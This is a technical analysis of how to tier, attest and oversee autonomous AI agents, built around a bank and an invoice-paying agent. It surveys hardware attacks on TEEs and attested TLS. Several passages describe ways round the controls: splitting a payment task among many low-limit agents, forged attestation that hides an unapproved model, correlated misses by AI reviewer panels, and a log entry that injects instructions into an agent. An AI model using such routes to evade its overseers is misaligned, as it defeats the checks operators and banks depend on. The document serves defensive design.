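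Many organisations will have to grade their own agents, since no authority exists to do it for them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a questionnaire for this. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, even if it scores 1 on every other dimension.

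Liu and colleagues' own examples show how hard the scoring is. Their rubric gives 3 for action authority to an agent with full authority to execute transactions, and 1 to an agent that only reads or advises. But their sample transaction agent, which handles purchases and payments, gets a 1 and is placed in the middle tier. The scheme also separates agents only weakly. Of the seven sample types, four are in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. If nearly every agent needs strict controls, the tiers lose much of their purpose. They acknowledge that scores are subjective, and defend the strictness as a way to catch dangerous properties early.

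For the invoice agent, the bank should set the tier for payments, because it is the party that has to refuse them. The wholesaler can assign the same agent a separate tier for access to the wholesaler's accounting records.

An agent's tier also needs review when the agent changes. AIGA requires new certification when an agent gains abilities or its operator swaps the model. Liu and colleagues add new integrations, wider data access and a different setting as reasons for review. Syed and colleagues also re-evaluate when a tool's interface or a policy changes. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites a four-level model in which agents earn more autonomy by proving trustworthy, so reviews can loosen controls as well as tighten them.

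Attestation can trigger some of these reviews automatically, because a new model or prompt changes the hash of the agent's manifest. It does not detect changes made outside the agent. For example, raising a payment limit changes a hash if the limit is in the agent's own policy file, but if the limit is in the bank's systems, the agent's evidence stays the same even though the agent can now do far more damage. The bank's staff would have to ensure that changing the limit there triggers a review of the agent's tier.

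In AIGA, changing an agent's tier also changes its identifier, which contains the tier, the region, a permanent serial number and a hash of the certificate. Services that keep a history of the agent should index it by the serial number alone.

### Splitting a risky task among harmless agents

The wholesaler could replace its invoice agent with twenty small ones, each with a limit of 500 euros. Each might qualify for a lower tier, yet together they can pay 10,000 euros in a single round. Dividing the work by function can be worse. One agent edits supplier records, a second prepares payment files and a third uploads whatever files it finds. None of them decides to pay anybody, but a false account number entered by the first passes straight through to the bank.

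ARC gives a multi-agent system the tier of its riskiest member. This handles a dangerous agent that directs harmless ones, but the system's tier stays low when every member scores low. Ganesan's delegation rule has a similar gap. A second agent's mandate must fall within the first one's and can't lower the minimum assurance level. But ten agents could each receive a mandate within a 10,000-euro limit and together spend 100,000 euros unless someone tracks the total.

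*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses counts to track the risk that an agent accumulates during a task. In one of its examples, a log entry tricks an agent into restarting a service over and over. The agent has permission for every restart, but the service never becomes available. RATION takes some limits from the user's request, such as at most 200 dollars per transfer or three emails in total, and blocks any call that would break them. It uses records of similar tasks to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something and the amount of text processed. By default, it sets these at a level that 95 per cent of harmless runs stayed below.

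On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent without making the agent less useful. On the other three, at most 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. The limits drawn from past tasks are soft, though. When an agent reaches one, RATION prompts it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half, so after six warnings the limit is more than eleven times the original. The counts also cover a single task execution, so twenty agents with separate counters could divide a task and stay below every limit. The attacks tested were hidden instructions, not attempts to divide a task among agents.

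The count therefore has to span agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) judges each action against the whole session's history. If one agent reads a sensitive file, it may forbid another from later pasting related values into a chat window, even though each action would look reasonable alone. *Who Governs the Machine?* proposes a running total of each agent's privileges across all systems. This would help against an agent that collects small permissions in many places, but not against twenty separate agents.

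For payments, the daily limit that the bank can enforce on the account to guard against clones also works here. The bank could also grade the whole workflow and apply the payment tier's controls to every agent that can influence a payment. The wholesaler would then have to disclose all of those agents, including the one that only edits supplier records.

### When approval is slow or unavailable

Strict tiers depend on quick answers. If T3's 100 milliseconds are a deadline, they conflict with AIGA's rule that two regions must agree on high-risk approvals. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Frankfurt and Singapore are more than 10,000 kilometres apart, so a round trip between them takes over 100 milliseconds, excluding processing time. A human review board needs minutes or hours.

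Syed and colleagues would base the permitted delay in each setting on the fastest plausible route to harm, instead of setting universal deadlines. An agent that controls machinery may need an override within a fraction of a second, while one that drafts clinical notes can wait for a doctor to sign them. A payment to a supplier is usually due in days, so the bank loses little by holding it for an hour.

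When an approval comes late, the situation may have changed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns that evidence can expire and that an approval may cover an earlier version of the action. For example, a clerk might approve a payment at nine o'clock, and the agent might correct the amount at ten. Ganesan's design prevents the old approval from covering the new amount by having the person sign a hash of the exact action, which can be used only once. The bank should still ask for new evidence when the payment goes out, because the attestation result from nine o'clock will have expired.

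People also tire of approving requests. AIGA's threat model includes attackers who flood reviewers with requests, hoping a harmful one slips through, which is one reason it uses a council of AI systems. Ganesan limits approvals to the actions named in the mandate, but notes that only user studies can show whether people read the prompts carefully.

If an agent can't reach the authority, its tier determines how long it may continue. In AIGA, T0 and T1 agents can work offline indefinitely, and T2 agents can work for an hour with stored approvals. T3 agents have five minutes before they must restrict themselves to operations approved as safe. Elsewhere, Aylward has an agent switch immediately to a backup region in restricted mode, and also lists an unreachable authority as grounds for automatic shutdown. An implementer would have to decide which rule comes first. A T2 vehicle, for example, can't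 safely shut down on a motorway, but it also shouldn't drive for an hour after an attacker jams its connection.

The invoice agent is easier to handle because it needs the bank's cooperation for every payment. An attacker might cut the agent's link to the verifier but not to the bank. AIGA requires services to check a token's expiry, so the bank would refuse payments once the last token expired, even though the agent's kernel would let it keep running for an hour.

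### Where the invoice agent belongs

The AIGA example closest to the invoice agent is the trading bot, which is at T2. The invoice agent handles money and confidential accounts, makes most payments on its own and can't easily reverse them, but it doesn't modify itself. Its confidential virtual machine and five-minute results already meet the T2 requirements. The sample policy would be stricter than the bank's, since it sends every payment above 1,000 dollars to a review board.

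The tier depends on what the agent can do without a person. Since the draft has no thresholds, this is one plausible reading:

| Version of the agent | Tier | Hardware | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes payments, and a clerk sends each one | T1 | None | Every hour |
| Pays up to 10,000 euros alone | T2 | One TEE | Every 5 minutes |
| Pays up to 1 million euros alone | T3 | At least two TEEs and a hardware security module | Continuous |

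The loss bound supports the last step. With payments a hundred times larger, the greatest possible loss in a 375-second window rises from 3.75 million to 375 million euros. To bring it back to 3.75 million by attestation alone, the bank would have to shorten the window to 3.75 seconds, which is close to continuous checking. It would be cheaper to keep the agent at T2 and have a person approve every payment above 10,000 euros, which would also limit what the agent could lose on its own to 3.75 million.

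Other tiered schemes would classify the deployment differently. Syed and colleagues would rate it "high" because it manages a financial account. Read literally, ARC's rubric puts the agent in the top tier at any payment limit, because it can execute transactions and reaches a third party's system. A contract that uses the term "high-risk agent" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scheme.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

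The EU AI Act also has four classes of risk. It bans some practices, sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems, requires certain other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Syed and colleagues point out that the Act classifies an agent by its purpose, field and role, not by its architecture.

An agent's class under the Act can therefore change independently of its technical tier. Paying a company's invoices isn't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and raising the payment limit from 10,000 to 1 million euros wouldn't change that. If the wholesaler used the same model to rank job applicants, the system could become high-risk even if it only read documents and wrote scores, a task that might rate T1 in AIGA. The bank can't infer an agent's legal class from its attestation evidence, since a hash doesn't record what the operator uses the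 agent for.

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. For now, the transparency duties are most likely to affect the invoice agent. According to Syed and colleagues, these duties extend to an agent that corresponds or negotiates for its user under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026. If the invoice agent emails a supplier about a missing delivery note, it may have to disclose that it is a machine.

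## What must be trusted at each tier?

When the invoice agent moves from AIGA's T1 to T2, the bank no longer has to trust the wholesaler's report about its own software, but it does have to trust the processor, the company that made it, and anyone who can physically reach it. Each higher tier replaces some trusted parties with others and doesn't necessarily reduce their number.

### Five levels of control

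Every tier also rests on three assumptions that the table omits: the reference values are correct, the verifier is honest, and the relying party refuses agents that fail attestation.

| Control level | Adversary it resists | Parties still trusted | Single failure that defeats it | AIGA tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only reporting | Outsiders who can't alter the machine | The operator and all its administrators | An altered program that hashes a clean copy of the approved code | T0 and T1 (stated) |
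| TPM | Somebody who changes files that the machine measures | The TPM's maker, the first code to run, and anyone who can read memory, such as the cloud provider | A flaw that lets an intruder in after the measurements | None stated; possibly T2 (analysis) |
| Single TEE | The machine's operator and cloud administrators, if they attack through software | The chip maker, the supplier of the firmware, anyone with physical access | A leaked attestation key, or one exploit for that design | T2 (stated) |
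| Several TEEs and a hardware key module | An attacker with an exploit for one design, if every TEE checks the same action | All the makers, and the developers of any software the TEEs share | A flaw in the shared software | T3 (stated) |
| Isolated facility under multi-party control | Remote attackers and any one insider | The equipment suppliers, and enough staff to form a quorum | A malicious component that staff bring in as a routine update | T4 (stated, but the quorum is analysis) |

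"Stated" means that Aylward assigns the control to that tier. The draft doesn't list trusted parties or failures for each tier, so everything in those columns is analysis.

The lowest row is uncertain because Aylward assigns software attestation to T0 and T1 but elsewhere requires every AIGA kernel to run in a TEE, a hardware security module or equivalent certified infrastructure. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out software-only agents.

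A TPM might count as the "certified hardware" that T2 permits as an alternative to a TEE. If a bank accepted this reading, the cloud provider could read the agent's payment key. *CCxTrust* (2024) combines TPMs with CPU and GPU TEEs and anchors trust in a certificate authority that the owner provides. This may appeal to a wholesaler that distrusts chip makers, but the bank would then depend on a key that the wholesaler controls.

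The key module at T3 stops a thief from copying the payment key, but it signs whatever the agent's program sends it. An intruder who controls the program can make payments without stealing the key.

### The chip maker's keys and firmware

*Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) says that trusting any TEE means assuming that the manufacturer has built in no back door and that its attestation keys remain secret. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, traces those keys on AMD's processors. AMD's private root key signs an intermediate key, which certifies the key that signs reports. One version of this signing key derives from secrets unique to the chip, and its reports can identify the chip. The other version derives from a seed that AMD holds for each participating cloud provider, which lets the provider move virtual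 machines between servers. Its reports identify the provider instead. Somebody who stole such a seed could probably forge reports for the provider's whole fleet without touching a server.

Both versions depend on the firmware's version number, so a verifier can reject reports from firmware with a known flaw. This check does not protect the verifier if someone steals AMD's root key.

The bank cannot inspect the factory either. If the manufacturer generates an attestation key outside the chip, the key must be unencrypted at some point in the process. Birkholz and colleagues note that protection at this point ranges from a secure enclave to a building with locked doors. If the chip generates its own key, the manufacturer must still prevent anyone from substituting another public key before certification.

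### Reference values and the verifier

Someone who can edit the reference values doesn't need to break any hardware. Adding the altered agent's hash to the approved list is enough.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by dividing the list between the platform's vendor and the customer. It is a public review draft from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The vendor supplies the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring programs, and the customer supplies those for its own containers. The customer can't override the vendor's values, so a corrupt administrator at the wholesaler couldn't approve a modified kernel. The administrator could still approve a modified agent, so the bank needs its own signature on the agent manifest.

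The verifier must also be trusted, because no hardware corrects its mistakes. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that it could first attest its own state to the relying party, here the bank. The bank would then know which program the verifier runs, but it would need reference values for that program and a way to check them. Even a genuine program could have the wrong settings. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured or tampered verifier could sign false passes, so they recommend including a hash of its policy in the evidence.

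A dishonest "publisher", the component that delivers verdicts to relying parties, might hide failures or resend old passes. Under the scheme, it can only forward results signed inside the TEE, and a public log keeps a second copy for comparison. If the publisher sends nothing for too long, the relying party treats the machine as untrusted. The recommended limit is twice the reporting interval, or two minutes with the default of 60 seconds.

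The log can expose a publisher that changes a verdict before passing it on, but not a verifier that reached a false verdict, since the false verdict would appear in both the log and the published result. The silence rule, like a short-lived result, cuts off honest agents during an outage.

### Refusal, custody and policy

No attestation result can force the bank to refuse a customer. A bank that earns good fees from the wholesaler may prefer to tolerate a warning. Spina and colleagues allow for a "learn mode", in which unusual behaviour raises an alert but the agent keeps its access while the operator refines the rules. An operator that finds enforcement inconvenient could stay in that mode. An auditor could check for this by presenting a test agent that ought to fail and seeing whether the bank turns it away.

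Physical custody matters because having the machine makes many attacks possible. If the wholesaler moves the agent from the cloud to an AMD server in its own office, the launch measurement can be the same even though the wholesaler now has the machine. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a verifier can accept specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer has endorsed. For the bank, this would mean keeping a list of acceptable chips or providers and checking every report against it.

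The authority that sets policy can undermine all the other protections. If it mistakenly permits payments of up to 1 million euros, even the best hardware will enforce that limit. In AIGA, the regional authority also certifies agents, checks their evidence and analyses their logs. Birkholz and colleagues tell implementers to make sure that security still holds when one organisation combines several roles. It might not hold in AIGA, because an intruder inside one regional authority could certify a bad agent, issue its liveness tokens and ignore warnings in the agent's logs. AIGA's two-region rule doesn't cover these routine steps.

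### How a cloud provider stays inside the boundary

Cloud companies sell confidential virtual machines on the promise that customers needn't trust the company. Eisoldt and colleagues examined whether this was true of five services from Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud in early 2025. Assuming that the hardware worked as designed, they asked who signed each service's evidence, which components it covered, and whether a customer could reproduce the measurements independently.

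| Service | What a customer could check | What kept the provider inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines (AMD) | A hardware report from start-up, and later measurements by a software TPM | A closed-source layer stores the report and runs the software TPM |
| Azure containers (AMD) | A hardware report with a hash of the container policy | The closed-source guest system enforces that policy |
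| AWS virtual machines (AMD) | A fresh hardware report, and firmware that anyone can rebuild | A closed-source AWS tool modifies the operating system image, which the report doesn't cover |
| Google virtual machines (AMD) | A fresh hardware report | The firmware is closed-source, and the report doesn't cover the operating system |
| Google virtual machines (Intel TDX) | A fresh hardware report that covers the operating system | The closed-source firmware records those measurements |

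None of the five met the standard of trusting only the hardware maker. A customer could compare closed-source firmware with a hash that the provider published, but a match shows only that the provider released the firmware, not what it does. On Azure's virtual machines, the hardware report was also generated at start-up and the customer couldn't add a nonce to it, so any proof of freshness had to come from Microsoft's software. Microsoft's optional verifier ran in an Intel SGX enclave, but it too was closed-source, and customers could only compare its measurement with a value from Microsoft.

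The gaps in the AWS and Google AMD services expose the bank to the wholesaler as well as to the cloud providers, which are the study's focus. The hardware report on these services covers only the firmware, so the wholesaler could alter the agent on its disk and restart the machine without changing the launch measurement. AMD's design can include the kernel and start-up files in that measurement if the hypervisor and firmware support it, but customers of these services couldn't install their own firmware. AWS offered a separate TPM that could measure the operating system, but it ran outside the protected machine, under Amazon's control.

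Hardware encryption in these services still keeps an ordinary administrator, or an intruder in the hypervisor, from copying the memory, so Eisoldt and colleagues go too far in concluding that the services are, strictly speaking, superfluous. To get around the encryption, the provider would have to put a back door into software that it distributes to customers, which involves more people and leaves more traces. The encryption removes the need to trust many of the provider's employees, though customers still have to trust the company itself.

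They suggest several reasons for the gap. Laws such as the US CLOUD Act can compel a provider to hand over data. Customers may lack the resources to supply firmware themselves. Some customers also worry mainly about each other and regard the provider as neutral. The bank and the wholesaler are close to this last case. The bank could reasonably choose to trust Amazon's TPM as evidence against the wholesaler, provided it recognises the choice and writes it into its policy.

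The details may have changed since early 2025. Microsoft, for instance, was already developing an open-source version of its closed layer.

### Four views of the same machine

Even with perfect evidence, the parties involved with an agent wouldn't all see the same things. Spina and colleagues distinguish the cloud provider, the tenant that rents the virtual machine, the developer or operator of the application, and the end user who sends it data.

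| Evidence | Cloud provider | Tenant | Developer or operator | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware report | Full | Full | Full | Through the attested connection |
| Firmware version | Full | Full | Full | Summary |
| Hash of the virtual machine's image | None | Full | Full | None |
| Container hashes and software list | None | None | Full | None |
| Checks on the kernel and on behaviour while running | None | None | Full | None |
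| Overall verdict | None | Signed | Signed | Through the connection or a status query |

Some of these limits are deliberate. A cloud provider that could see the containers would defeat the purpose of renting a confidential machine.

The wholesaler is both tenant and operator, so it sees nearly everything. The bank is an outsider, most like the end user, and would see proof of the hardware and an overall verdict. According to Spina and colleagues, all parties receive the same verdict and differ only in the supporting evidence they can see. But the operator, here the wholesaler, sets the rules for acceptable run-time behaviour, so a "pass" could mean only that the wholesaler's agent obeys the wholesaler's own rules. The bank would also need the container hashes, which this scheme shows only to the operator.

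Relying parties can also choose which routes they accept for evidence. The chain of signatures may lead directly to the chip maker's root key, or it may pass through a service run by the cloud provider or the hardware maker. Spina and colleagues expect end users to accept only the direct route by default, since they didn't choose the provider. That default could exclude many AI agents. In the framework's example, the CPU's evidence takes the direct route, but the GPU's goes through a service run by the GPU's maker.

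Even the strictest choice requires some trust in the cloud provider. On Google's AMD machines, the signatures led directly to AMD, but AMD's hardware had measured and signed Google's closed firmware. Spina and colleagues also rely on the provider to prevent physical attacks, so a party that declares itself "provider-independent" still trusts the provider's physical security and staff.

Ordinary network equipment can further limit what the end user can verify. Many load balancers and web firewalls decrypt traffic and encrypt it again, so the user's connection ends there instead of at the TEE. The user can no longer match the connection's key to the one in the evidence. Spina and colleagues write that this affects most real deployments. They recommend load balancers that pass encrypted traffic through without decrypting it, or a second encrypted channel inside the first.

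### When a second TEE helps

Aylward argues that an attacker at T3 would need working exploits for several hardware designs at once. Whether this is true depends on what each TEE does.

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking any one TEE design in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If two independent TEEs must both approve every payment, the attacker must break both to force a false approval, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if each TEE holds a copy of the payment key, the attacker can steal the key by breaking either one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, almost twice the chance with a single TEE.

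Aylward's example of a diverse pair is a CPU's TEE and a security chip. A security chip is too small to run a language model, so in practice it would probably measure the software while the CPU runs it. A single exploit that breaks the CPU's isolation after launch gives an attacker control of the agent, and the chip goes on signing the old, correct measurement. A CPU paired with a GPU has a similar weakness, because each protects a different part of the computation and the prompts pass through both.

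For the invoice agent, duplicating the payment check would be better than duplicating the model. Two machines from different manufacturers could each compare a proposed payment with the rules and sign it with a separate key, and the bank would require both signatures. The model would run only once, because two runs may give different answers.

The calculation above also assumed independent failures. Let p be the chance that one TEE fails and β the share of failures that would affect both. Then, approximately,

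chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 5 per cent, the result is 0.25 per cent when β is zero and about 1.2 per cent when a fifth of failures are shared. When all failures are shared, it is 5 per cent, so the second TEE adds nothing. Several things can increase β:

- **A shared vendor.** Intel TDX and Intel SGX look like two designs, but an SGX enclave signs the evidence for TDX machines, as Eisoldt and colleagues explain. Somebody who extracted the enclave's key could forge evidence for both.
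- **Shared code.** *TNIC* (2025) describes a TEE that contains an entire Linux kernel, with at least two million lines of code. If both TEEs run that kernel, one flaw could open both. Different software would avoid this, but *TNIC* also warns that mixing TEEs with different security properties makes it harder to build a correct system.
- **A shared operator.** If one cloud provider supplies closed firmware for both machines, the second TEE offers little protection against that provider.

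*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong et al., 2026) divides a secret into shares so that any t + 1 of them are enough to reconstruct it, while t or fewer reveal nothing. It cites SVR3, a key-recovery system for the messaging service Signal, which spreads shares across different TEEs and cloud providers. TeeDAO also replaces the shares periodically, so an attacker can't combine a share stolen before a replacement with one stolen after it.

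TeeDAO assumes that different TEEs require different exploits and that an attacker never controls more than t of its 3t + 1 machines at once. The second condition is hard to meet with few kinds of TEE. If each machine holds one share and there are only three kinds, at least t + 1 machines must use the same kind, and a single exploit that works on all of them would reveal the secret. The prototype ran on three platforms: Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, a Chinese design. Xu and colleagues treat each hardware version as a separate implementation, but this helps only if an exploit for one version fails on the others. TeeDAO also relies on manufacturers to publish flaws, so it can't remove a broken TEE until they do.

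### When more approvers help

AIGA applies the same reasoning to people and AI systems that approve changes. Five "diverse" AI systems review each proposed change, but Aylward doesn't define the term.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine language models from seven model families add to one another. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of effectively independent votes is

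effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. For five judges, the formula gives 1.95, and no number of similar judges would reach 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same error patterns should have reached a majority accuracy of about 94 per cent. Better methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11 per cent of that gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

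The unanimous errors matter most for AIGA. Under the stricter reading of its rules, one warning sends a proposal to people, so a dangerous change gets through only if all five AI systems miss it. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, so any five of them were all wrong at least that often. Five independent judges with the same average error rate would all be wrong on about 0.4 per cent of the items.

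Reviewing code changes is a different task, and people often disagree about the sentences in this test, so the percentages won't carry over directly. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. An operator of AIGA should measure how often its reviewers make the same errors on changes known to be dangerous, rather than rely on the number of different brands among them.

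The formula gives a worse result for AIGA's fleet votes on shutdown orders. If all the agents run the same model and make the same errors, φ is 1, and a thousand agents provide one effective vote. Aylward argues that nobody can invent extra voters without stealing most of the fleet's TEE-protected keys. But if the whole fleet uses one TEE design, a single exploit may be enough to steal those keys.

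Human approvers can be correlated too. Five board members who work for the same company can all come under pressure from the same chief executive. A quorum is a better safeguard if its members have different employers and look at different evidence.

### Objections to a central verifier

A verifier that serves thousands of relying parties could shut out a competitor's agents, a government could order it to approve or reject particular agents, and a break-in would affect every relying party. The usual design encourages this concentration of power. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a relying party that accepts a verifier's signed results needs to trust one organisation instead of many hardware makers.

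The bank can rely less on any one verifier by using several. With two, a corrupt verifier can let a bad agent in if the bank accepts a pass from either, or keep a good agent out if the bank requires both. Requiring passes from two out of three prevents one corrupt verifier from doing either, and keeps the service running when one is offline. But the verifiers must fail independently. If all three ran the Project Veraison code that didn't compare nonces, all three would accept the same replayed evidence.

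Somebody also has to decide which verifiers to accept. Segat finds no existing way for organisations that distrust one another to agree on this, and proposes recording accepted verifiers' keys on a shared ledger. Members would admit or remove a verifier under common rules, and everyone could see the change. Individual attestations wouldn't use the ledger, so it wouldn't slow them down. Segat hasn't built this, and leaves open the choice of ledger and the rules for changing it. A majority of members could still exclude a competitor, though not secretly.

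Attestation raises a privacy concern because its evidence can reveal a great deal. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it can identify users and show an attacker which machines run weak firmware. AIGA would collect much more, because its agents upload logs of each attempted action, with its context and result. A regional authority could use these logs to learn whom the wholesaler pays and how much. From T3 upwards, the authority can also demand reports on an agent's reasoning.

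Spina and colleagues address part of this by placing the verifier inside the protected machine or beside it. Raw evidence stays there, and relying parties receive only a signed verdict. This makes the verifier less independent, because an attacker who breaks the TEE may gain control of both the agent and its verifier. Their public log could also compromise privacy by revealing when a company's machines failed their checks.

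Another reply is direct anonymous attestation, in which a machine proves that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. This could work for a shop's chatbot, whose users only need to know that it runs approved software. The bank has to know which customer's agent is asking for money and be able to block that agent, so it can't offer the invoice agent anonymity. But it can limit what the verifier learns by keeping supplier names and payment amounts out of the evidence.

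## Have the trust assumptions held up under attack?

Whichever verifier the bank accepts, its verdict is only as reliable as the evidence it checks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers bypassed attestation on commercial processors and in working products by attacking the connection that carries the evidence, the server that produces it, the isolation inside the processor, and the firmware.

### The connection: who is at the other end?

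Several products send attestation evidence during the TLS handshake, an approach called attested TLS. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) formally analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal called TLS-a. Both send evidence where a server would normally send its certificate, so the client learns which software it has reached but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

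The wrong server passes with true evidence because a copy of the approved program has the same measurement on any genuine chip. Suppose the wholesaler's accounting database sends its records to any machine that proves it is running the invoice agent. An intruder could start a copy of the agent on a server at home and divert the database's connection to it. The server's TEE would still protect the records unless the intruder could read its memory. A single broken TEE would then endanger every connection that relies on attestation alone.

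In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from the right machine, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. The attacker needs the private key that the TEE is using for the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026), an individual IETF draft, reports an analysis of seven ways to bind evidence to a connection. Relay attacks still succeed in this analysis, even though its model already rules out diversion.

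| Method | What the evidence is tied to | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's AI processing for WhatsApp |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | – |
| 3 | A value that TLS derives early in the handshake | – |
| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | The attestation nonce and the early value | – |
| 6 | The attestation nonce and the public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
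| 7 | The attestation nonce, the early value and the public key | An early version of an IETF draft, since withdrawn |

The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that searches models of protocols for attacks. They checked whether each of seven methods ties the evidence to the secret the two ends share, to the keys that encrypt the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the data afterwards. They proved all seven insecure. Their own repair would tie the evidence to the handshake keys, but they doubt that any method confined to the handshake can tie it to the data keys.

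The invoice agent puts a nonce and a public key into its evidence, as Cocos AI does. The analysis covers only servers that attest to clients, so its proof doesn't apply directly to the agent, which attests as a client. But the agent relies on the same assumption that the connection's private key stays inside the TEE. If the key leaked, the wholesaler could show the approved machine's evidence while another machine talked to the bank.

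### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

Cocos AI runs AI workloads on private data in confidential virtual machines. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. An attacker who has extracted the connection's key, through physical access or a side channel, can impersonate the service and receive whatever the client sends. The entry, last modified in June 2026, lists no patch and no complete workaround, but current firmware, certificates on both sides and stricter checks of the hardware report reduce the risk.

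Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write in *TLS and TEEs* that none of the analysed methods achieves even the weakest of the three bindings. They plan to adopt the researchers' repair first, then explore attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory on 29 July 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its code that month, and the IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors. A later revision of the critical draft (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists further flaws under disclosure, four of them provisionally rated critical.

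*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) found that nothing in Meta's attestation evidence proved it was recent, so an attacker who broke one TEE could have replayed its report and keys indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch by adding the client's TLS random number to every report. The fix stops replay, but it is method 1 in the table, and the draft lists Meta's system as vulnerable to relay.

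The draft gives CVE-2026-33697 a severity of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 2.5 to 5.9 for several processor flaws, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because the worst physical attacks have no score and a relay requires the attacker to steal a key first. The draft also goes too far in concluding that attestation within the handshake does AI agents more harm than good. Such attestation still stops an attacker who hasn't broken the TEE, though it adds little protection once the key has leaked.

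Mihalcea's draft for the IETF now calls for evidence bound both to the connection and to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. The connection binding addresses relay, and the identifier addresses diversion. The proposal described earlier for attestation over an open connection would also address relay, although one of its authors also leads the research against the rival approach. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that, under this proposal, the first data would flow before attestation finishes. The bank would have to hold back payments until then.

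*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) offers another repair. Attestation shows that the server's key material for the current connection came from inside the TEE, and the ordinary certificate remains a separate check of identity. None of these repairs helps if an attacker can forge the evidence.

### Physical custody: forged evidence from up-to-date processors

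Three attacks published in September and October 2025 require physical access to a server's memory hardware. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. TEE.fail, from the same team as WireTap, later extended that work to newer processors.

| Attack | Processors | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon (SGX) | An SGX attestation key |
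| Battering RAM | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon (SGX) | Access to protected memory, which can include attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | A way around an earlier firmware fix, and hidden back doors in virtual machines |
| TEE.fail | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX and TDX) | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | AMD Zen 5 EPYC (SEV-SNP) | Signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine |

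These attacks are cheap. WireTap's equipment cost under 1,000 dollars, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) give the same figure for their own attack, compared with earlier estimates of around 170,000 dollars. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who builds such systems.

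The Intel result in TEE.fail is the most damaging for attestation. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's own status check rated it "UpToDate". With the key stolen from it, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked for software running outside any TEE. One key worked for both because SGX and TDX depend on the same Intel-signed component.

The forgery extended to GPUs. Designers tie a GPU's report to a CPU's by placing one inside the other, but this works only if the CPU's report is genuine. Chuang and colleagues used forged TDX evidence to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran an unprotected language-model application that passed the checks. In the invoice case, a wholesaler with such a key could run any model and still show the bank the approved one.

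#### Why vendors call this out of scope

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Arm also took this position on Battering RAM.

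The vendors designed server TEEs for data centres, where the hardware defends against hostile software and the operator guards the building. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to the move from SGX on personal computers, which protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, to servers that protect up to a terabyte. Intel chose a simpler form of memory encryption to protect that much memory. An agent with its own language model would hardly fit in 512 megabytes, so going back to the older design isn't an option.

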